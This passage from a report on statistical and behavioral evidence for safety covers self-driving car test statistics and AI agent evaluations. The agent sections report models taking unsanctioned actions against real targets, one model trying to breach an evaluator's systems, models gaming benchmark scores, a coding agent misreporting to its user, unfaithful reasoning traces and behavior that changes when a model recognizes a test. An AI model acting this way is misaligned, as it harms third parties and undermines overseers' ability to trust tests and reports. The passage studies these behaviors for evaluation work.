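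The speed-up depends on the testers knowing where the danger is. In the example, the car might also fail in 1 of 100,000 ordinary encounters because of a flaw nobody suspects. Its true crash rate would then be about 12 per million, six times the estimate, but the 5,000 ordinary tests would have a 95% chance of showing no such failure. The estimate also depends on the traffic data. If pedestrians step out at close range ten times as often as the testers assumed, the true rate is about ten times the estimate, however many tests they run.

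### What standards and UN rules require

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case. It lists the topics that the case must address, including testing, but sets no particular road test or pass mark. ISO 21448 covers hazards in a system that is working as designed, such as a detector that fails to recognize an unusual pedestrian. Kusano and colleagues quote its aim of "maximizing the coverage of known hazardous scenarios." ISO 34502 describes how to do this with scenario tests and gives two kinds of safety target. One is a limit on how often dangerous behavior may occur, such as once in a given number of hours. Checking it requires data on how often each situation arises. The other target is that the car must prevent any crash that a competent and careful human driver would prevent, and checking this requires only a reference driver to compare the car with.

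The UN rules for fully automated driving consist of two regulations with matching technical requirements, because countries belong to different treaties. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for the Global Technical Regulation on June 24, 2026, and three countries abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which collects the UN session reports. The UN forum adopted the second regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, in the same week. ERTICO (2026), a European transport partnership, gave a start date of late July 2026, while a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The dates may refer to different regulations.

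The new rules rely mainly on the safety case and on monitoring after launch, but manufacturers still have to test. According to a summary of the Global Technical Regulation from GlobalAutoRegs, validation must include simulation, track tests and real-world tests. Officials are also drafting guidance on how to show that a simulator is credible and on the tests authorities may run to confirm a manufacturer's results. A version is due for discussion in September 2026. An annex to the rules lists behaviors of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, so the choice of situations is not left entirely to the manufacturer.

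Under the new UN rules, a manufacturer can't offer heat maps or written rationales in place of tests. These explanations also wouldn't meet the aims of ISO 21448 or ISO 34502, which concern how a car performs across scenarios. UL 4600 gives developers more freedom in choosing evidence, so an explanation could support part of a safety case, but the standard also requires testing. Regulation 157 does require one kind of explanation, a description of the system's architecture and how it carries out its logic. This description helps inspectors decide what to test, but the manufacturer must still show in tests that the car stops for pedestrians.

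## Road records and the statistics of rare failures

Scenario tests can include only the situations that engineers have listed or found. Ordinary driving also includes situations nobody thought of, and each kind turns up as often as it does in real use, so an assessor can estimate a failure rate directly from the record. But rare failures take a great deal of driving to measure.

### What a clean record shows

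Suppose the braking model fails with probability $p$ in each pedestrian encounter, and that the encounters are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance of $n$ encounters in a row without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 clean encounters is about 5%, and if $p$ is higher, the chance is smaller still. A company with 30,000 clean encounters can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its model fails at most once in 10,000. For any confidence level $C$,

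$$(1-p)^n = 1 - C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $C$ = 0.95 and $p$ = 0.0001, the exact answer is 29,956 encounters. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, so after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. This shortcut is called the rule of three.

The 95% means that a model too unsafe to meet the claim would pass this test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the claim is true. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the model, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favorable prior that the known facts allow.

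A record that includes failures has to be longer to support the same claim. One failure raises the requirement from 30,000 encounters to about 47,400, and two raise it to about 63,000. A company with logs of 50,000 encounters could therefore support the claim if the model had failed once but not if it had failed twice, even though two failures in 50,000 is an observed rate of only 0.4 in 10,000.

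This much driving is feasible. At one encounter every ten hours, 100 cars running day and night would meet 30,000 pedestrians in 125 days. Making the encounters independent is harder. If the cars passed the same 300 street corners 100 times each, and the model tends to do the same thing at the same corner, the log might provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. The bound would then be 1%, a hundred times too high. The encounters also have to match the operational profile, because 30,000 clean encounters in daylight don't bound the failure rate at night.

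### Fifty heat maps

A company that shows a regulator 50 heat maps is also presenting a sample, and the same formula applies to it. Suppose the company picked 50 encounters at random, made a map of each, and the regulator found all 50 satisfactory. Suppose also that a satisfactory map is worth as much as a passed braking test. The 95% bound on the failure rate would be

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

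That is 5.8%, or about one failure in 17 encounters, 580 times the rate in the braking claim. To support the claim, the regulator would have to inspect 30,000 maps without finding a bad one, which would take 500 hours at a minute per map.

Both assumptions are generous. Fifty good maps put an upper limit only on the rate of bad maps, and a car can fail to brake after a good map or brake properly after a bad one. Companies also rarely pick the examples at random. In Florez-Zela's study, the maps could explain only successful detections, so a sample of any size would have left out the missed pedestrians.

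One good explanation might provide as much evidence as thousands of tests if it reveals a mechanism that works the same way in every encounter. But the company would have to show that the mechanism covers every encounter, as Gross and colleagues did for their tiny networks, and a collection of heat maps doesn't show that.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers of aircraft controls faced the same problem decades ago, with far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system exactly at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing several copies at once divides the expected wait for the first failure by the number of copies.

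| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are the shortest possible tests, and one failure is not enough to estimate a rate. A test with no failures would have to run about three times as long to establish the target with 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

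They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years, and at one input a month it falls to 16 days. Flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, don't qualify. Braking for pedestrians comes closer, since a simulator can skip the hours between encounters, provided its pedestrians are realistic. Someone also has to decide whether each response was correct, which can take longer than the test.

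Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a person with no other information should expect after watching a program run for $t$ hours without failing. They calculated that its chance of running for another $s$ hours without failing is $t/(t+s)$, so it has an even chance of running for another $t$ hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of running for another million is about one in a thousand. They concluded that adding evidence from good engineering practice, a history of repairs or a redundant design to the operating record helps, but not enough to validate the most extreme reliability requirements.

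Under their rule, a system that has handled 30,000 encounters without a failure has an even chance of failing in the next 30,000. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each averaging one encounter every ten hours, would have that many in about four days.

### How many miles would be enough

Road safety targets are less strict than aircraft targets. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which at 25 mph is about 2,700 times the hourly failure rate in Butler and Finelli's example. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula for clean records to this death rate. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that an automated car causes no more deaths per mile, testers would still have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to do this. One death would raise the requirement to about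 435 million miles.

A run without deaths shows only that the death rate is below a limit. To estimate the rate, testers have to observe some deaths. At 95% confidence, the relative margin of error on a count of $x$ deaths is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$, so an estimate within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. A safer car takes longer to test, because a car with half the death rate has to drive twice as far to produce 96 deaths.

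Less severe outcomes are much easier to measure because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, driving about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about how safe self-driving cars are in terms of deaths and injuries. They called for other testing methods, warned that some uncertainty would remain even then, and recommended regulations that could change with the technology. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

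### What the driverless record can settle

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But the demonstration they described requires a single unchanging system to drive that distance with no deaths, and Waymo's total combines many software versions. Waymo also drove almost all of those miles in commercial service, so this evidence did not exist when it first had to decide whether to launch.

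The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, has independently analyzed part of the record. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the descriptions of hundreds of incidents and kept only those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

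After 50 million miles, many narrower questions remained open. Waymo's cars had one such crash with a pedestrian, which put the estimated rate 76% below the human rate, but the interval ran from 97% below to 69% above. For cyclists, three crashes gave an estimated rate 19% above the human rate, with an even wider interval. There were no fatal crashes, but at the human rate only about 1.1 would be expected over that distance, and the chance of having none would be about one in three.

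Waymo's own comparison covers all 271.3 million miles and is more informative about pedestrians and cyclists. It uses the crash reports filed with the government, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The table gives the number of crashes involving its cars and the number Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The first three rows are approximate.

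| Outcome | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 440 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 |

All these differences are too large to be due to chance. For a count of seven, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 14, far below 93. Even the pedestrian figure is not a failure rate per encounter, because Waymo doesn't publish the number of encounters, and a car that fails to brake may still not hit the pedestrian. A single crash can also matter for reasons a rate doesn't capture. In January 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school.

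Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have roughly six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's total must be between zero and about three, since the third row of the table includes deaths. At the human rate, the chance of one or fewer is less than 2%, but the chance of three or fewer is about 15%. So whether the difference is statistically significant could depend on one or two crashes, and on whether the human rate is a fair match for the places where Waymo drives.

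The IIHS and Waymo analyses both find that Waymo has about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they use very different figures for the human rate. In San Francisco, the IIHS study uses a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's analysis uses 6.71. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study covers the whole urban area. Both analyses favor Waymo in San Francisco, but the size of its advantage in any one city is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

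Part of the reduction in injuries is because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they compare Waymo with human drivers as a whole rather than with careful ones. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale." Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, which are needed to calculate their crash rates.

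### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes how this happened. The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

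When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. Between September 25 and November 14, police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, about one per 1.2 million miles. If the fault had been present from the start, the earlier 100 million miles would probably have produced dozens of citations, even allowing for school holidays. The record was long enough to reveal a fault this common, but Waymo had accumulated it with earlier software that didn't have the fault.

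None of these events ended in a collision, so they do not appear in the crash counts. A crash record can therefore look excellent while cars repeatedly break a rule that protects children. Counts of the violations also differ by source. A letter that NHTSA raised with Waymo listed 19 documented violations of Texas and Austin law, while Waymo's report listed 12 citations for all its cities.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and November 17. The causal explanation helped the engineers decide what to change, but it did not guarantee that the problem was over. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a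 preliminary account by federal accident investigators, the worker answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This time the cause may have been the worker's mistake, which a heat map of the driving model would not have revealed.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the software fix had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The review is not a finding that the fix failed, and some of these incidents may have had other causes. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The regulator needed a record of the repaired cars' driving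 to learn how often they would pass a school bus, because it could not work this out from an explanation of the original fault.

### Software updates and new cities

The formula for clean records assumes that $p$ stays the same across trials, but a software update can change it. Suppose a company has 30,000 clean encounters, 28,000 with the old version of its model and 2,000 with the new one. The new version's own record only bounds its failure rate at 15 in 10,000. To count the other 28,000, the company has to argue that the update didn't change how the model brakes for pedestrians. It could support this by running the same scenario tests on both versions. Saying that nobody touched the braking code would not be enough, because Waymo's school bus fault appeared in a feature that the engineers had not set out to change.

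Waymo defends combining versions in its crash statistics. It argues that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version, and that researchers commonly pool several makers' products when studying a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far. Waymo assesses the safety of a new release separately, using its safety case and pre-launch tests.

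A developer could also argue that updates mostly remove faults, so the old record understates how safe the new version is. Crash data give this some support. Teoh and colleagues note that their 68% reduction is consistent with the 64% and 55% found in earlier studies, and infer that the company has maintained its level of safety while changing its technology and expanding. But an average over all crashes can hide a new fault in one rare situation.

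Butler and Finelli examined a more ambitious version of the argument, in which engineers plot how the failure rate falls with each repair and extrapolate the trend. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The trend would have to continue through 23 repairs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. The method is more practical for modest targets, but it still assumes that each change improves the program.

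Expanding to a new city changes the operational profile, so the existing record can become weaker evidence even if the software stays the same. The evidence for Waymo is fairly encouraging. Its injury crash rate was between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five places where it publishes comparisons, although the human crash rates it uses for those places vary more than threefold. A sixth city with similar streets and weather might well have a similar rate. However, none of the five gets much snow, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in it.

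New kinds of road raise the same problem. Waymo leaves freeways out of its crash comparisons because it has driven too few miles on them. In June 2026 it recalled its software because, according to NHTSA, a car could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. It issued another recall that year because, according to NHTSA, cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. In both cases, Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain by restricting freeway driving and tightening its weather limits. According to its report to NHTSA, it began to resume freeway service on June 25, nine days after it started updating the software. Waymo was still restricting freeway driving during those nine days, so the updated software can have driven only a few driverless freeway miles by then. By the rule of three, it would take about three million freeway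 miles without the fault to show with 95% confidence that it now occurs less than once per million miles.

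## Tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking system. Behavioral evidence about agents is faster to collect than driving records from self-driving cars, because a developer can run thousands of tests on computers without waiting for events on the road. It is also harder to interpret, because the same agent may do a task well on one run and badly on the next, and recent models can often distinguish tests from real use.

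### How a test works

τ-bench, which simulates customer service, is a typical benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). In its airline tasks, the agent deals with a simulated customer who wants, say, to change a flight. It works in a mock booking system and has commands for looking up, changing and refunding bookings. A piece of software known as a scaffold passes each command to the booking system and returns the result, until the agent finishes. A grader then decides whether the run passed.

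The grader can check the final state, for example by comparing the database with the one a correct run would leave. It can also check the transcript, the full log of messages and commands, usually by having another language model read it. An agent that refunds the right amount without checking who the customer is would pass the first check but fail the second. In ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday office tasks, agents broke a safety rule in 2,589 (10%) of the 26,151 runs that produced a correct result, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules*.

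*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole run for this reason. It also warns that a different sample of tasks or a different judge can change how agents rank. A developer who uses a language model as the judge should therefore compare its verdicts with human verdicts on some of the transcripts.

### Why one run is not enough

An agent that behaves well in 99% of runs has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 runs without a lapse. If a company gave it 100 tasks a day, the agent would lapse at least once on about 63% of days.

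A short test can miss even frequent lapses. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a single run would include no such actions 79% of the time, and a set of five runs would include none 31% of the time.

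Developers summarize repeated runs in two quite different ways. The measure pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability $p$ and the runs are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

The table compares two agents that both succeed in 80% of runs. Agent A always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent B succeeds in 80% of runs on each task.

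| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

A programmer who can check five attempts and keep the best would prefer agent B. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised would prefer agent A, because staff can take over the tasks it always gets wrong.

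τ-bench's creators introduced pass^k, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used the benchmark in a broader study of reliability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. Each model attempted each task five times. The gap between pass@k and pass^k was substantial for every model, according to Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which presents the results.

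Rabanser and colleagues also score consistency directly. If the agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its runs on a task, that task scores $(2s-1)^2$, and the agent's consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.36. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score is of little use without the success rate.

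Over the 24 months of releases, success rates rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats, but just rewording the instructions made many do worse. A developer who tests only one wording of each request may therefore overestimate how well an agent will serve real customers.

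An unreliable agent would be less of a problem if it could tell people when to check its work. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after every task. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 80% confidence every time, which doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Newer models' confidence separated successes from failures better on τ-bench, but not noticeably better on GAIA.

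The newest models in the study also broke safety rules less often, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. The study's safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the violations' average severity, with minor violations counted as 0.25 and severe ones as 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of runs therefore scores 0.99, the same as one with severe violations in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but a safety case would also have to report severe violations separately from minor ones.

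The sample is too small to support a strict safety claim. Each model ran 26 τ-bench tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. By the formula for clean records, 130 runs without a violation would show only that the violation rate is below 2.3%, and five runs of the same task are not fully independent. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

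### Faulty benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Such problems are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, a run could pass without completing the task or fail despite completing it, and seven had tasks that an agent could complete without the skill being tested or couldn't complete even with it. The table gives some of the errors the paper reports, including some that other researchers had found.

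| Benchmark | Tasks | Error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Customer service | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | An agent can score 100% without completing any task |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Scores are 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | Errands on websites | Scores are 5.2% too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are wrong |

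The τ-bench error matters most for safety. Some of its customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that sends empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. This agent outscored one based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, which got 35%. An agent that does nothing will pass any test that only checks for forbidden actions. A developer can expose the problem by running a do-nothing agent and publishing its score.

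On SWE-bench Verified, an agent succeeds if its repair passes a set of prepared software tests, but a repair can pass them and still be wrong in unusual cases. KernelBench tested code on too narrow a range of inputs. It also left the correct answers in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's code could read them. Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist based on problems like these. When they applied it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the overestimate of agents' performance fell by 33 percentage points.

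Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look worse than they are. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, success rates rose significantly and safety scores improved for almost every agent, so the faulty tasks probably caused some of the apparent safety problems on the full benchmark.

Agents can also exploit a faulty test. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The tendency to cheat varies widely between models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that, in tests by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two models may therefore get the same benchmark score in different ways,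 and the developer has to read transcripts to find out how.

### Forecasting rare behaviors

Even a safety benchmark without errors typically contains only hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a model answers 1,000 test queries without a failure, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow millions of failures a day.

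*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information out of each query. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Researchers can estimate this probability by asking the same query many times. If the behavior is giving one specific harmful answer, they can calculate it with much less computation from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of that answer.

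Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only 1 in $n$ queries exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, allows three basic shapes for the upper end of a distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them. It implies that

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are positive constants. They fit these to the ten highest values in the test set, then extend the curve to much larger $n$.

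For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the worst query has 10⁻². Narrowing the group tenfold, from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000, has halved the exponent from −4 to −2. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10⁻¹, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻⁰·⁵, or 32%. Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have produced no harmful answer, yet the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in three.

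To check their method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the results for larger ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sizes, including test sets as small as 100, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The average absolute error was less than 0.02, because most of the probabilities were very small. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

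Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and looked for a keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time when the probability for the worst query would exceed one half. The researchers also gave a model various job descriptions and forecast how often it would choose the power-seeking option in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05. However, answers to such questions may have little to do with what an agent does when it has real tools.

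The forecasting method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. This will often be false, because people who try to misuse a model adapt to its answers and customers find new uses for it. The ten highest values in a test set also depend partly on luck, and a dangerous kind of query may not appear in the set at all. Jones and colleagues verified forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They think the curve would extend to billions, but checking this would be expensive. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast as a warning that a model needs more work, but it would be weaker support for a claim that a behavior will never appear.

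### What reasoning traces leave out

Agents usually write a reasoning trace before they act, and a developer might hope to use it to learn why an agent behaved well and whether it will continue to. To test whether traces include the factors that influenced an answer, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a remark that favors one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably influenced it, and researchers check the trace for any mention of that influence.

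Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test with multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, described the cue's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. At that rate, if a cue decided 100 of DeepSeek-R1's answers, a reviewer who read every reasoning trace would find 59 of them and miss the other 41.

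The omission rate also depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A developer who had tested only harmful hints would have concluded that the reasoning traces were almost complete. So developers can't assume that an omission rate measured on one kind of influence applies to another.

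Planted hints are arguably artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions, partly by asking pairs of yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were opposite. A model sometimes gave the same answer to both and supported it with different arguments. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely. As with the driving models, the researchers had to compare behavior across several runs to discover that a reasoning trace was misleading.

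A trace can still be more accurate than the agent's report to its user. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, the agent wrote in its trace that it had removed a failing test but told the user in its summary that the tests had been converted, which anyone who read the trace could have caught.

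The traces from AISI's hacking test were less helpful. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A reviewer who took the trace at face value would have blamed an honest misunderstanding, but the model's answers to direct questions cast doubt on that explanation.

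### Evaluation awareness

The main objection to relying on tests alone is that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. A neural network that controls a car's brakes shows no sign of recognizing that a test track is for testing, but a language model is trained on a lot of text about AI testing and may recognize that it is probably being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. If it makes a model behave better, even thousands of test runs without a failure would be weak evidence of how the model will behave after release.

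Statements of this awareness have become common in some models. They appeared in 10% to 15% of behavioral audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. But Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, observed this awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, Forkast reports.

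AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest figure. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. This doesn't show that the model was convinced it was being tested, or that it acted differently as a result. It also doesn't show how often the same thought would occur in real work. If the thought were just as common there, behavior in the tests might be a fair guide to behavior in use.

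A clean record is much weaker evidence if the awareness might affect behavior. Suppose a model behaved well in all of 1,000 such runs. If the awareness had no effect, the formula for clean records would put the failure rate below 0.3%. If it might explain the good behavior, only the 40 runs without it would count, and the limit would rise to about 7%. Even some of those 40 may be doubtful, because a model can represent that it is in a test without writing so. Researchers therefore also measure evaluation awareness in internal activations.

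cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, accordingly asks developers to report how much behavior changes as well as how often the awareness appears. Some experiments have measured this by changing what the model believes. In a talk, Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing evaluation awareness made covert harmful behavior more frequent and adding it made such behavior less frequent. Here the tests made the model look safer than it was.

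Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Models did substantially better when told the test's actual aim and substantially worse when told a false one. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the aim wrong. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

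This may explain a result that seems to conflict with theirs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with the added line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reveals the aim of the test as well as its existence. It had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a change that large in one setting is reason enough for a developer to repeat its own tests with and without such a line.

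Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Mythos 5 reasoned that real people were simulated, and a model could make the same mistake once deployed. The absence of harmful behavior is harder to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI said it could not rule out that awareness of the tests had affected their behavior. Their reasoning traces would not have settled the question, because the models wrote them in the same tests and that awareness could have affected the traces too.

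Developers have started to rely less on staged tests. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI combines them with monitoring of agents in use and with audits that try to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI also simulates deployment before release. According to *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, it takes real conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each conversation and has the new model continue from there. This gives the new model fewer clues that it is being tested, and situations occur about as often as they do in real use. But because the conversations were with an older model, they include few of the tasks that people will attempt only once a more capable agent is available.

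## Audits that look inside language models before release

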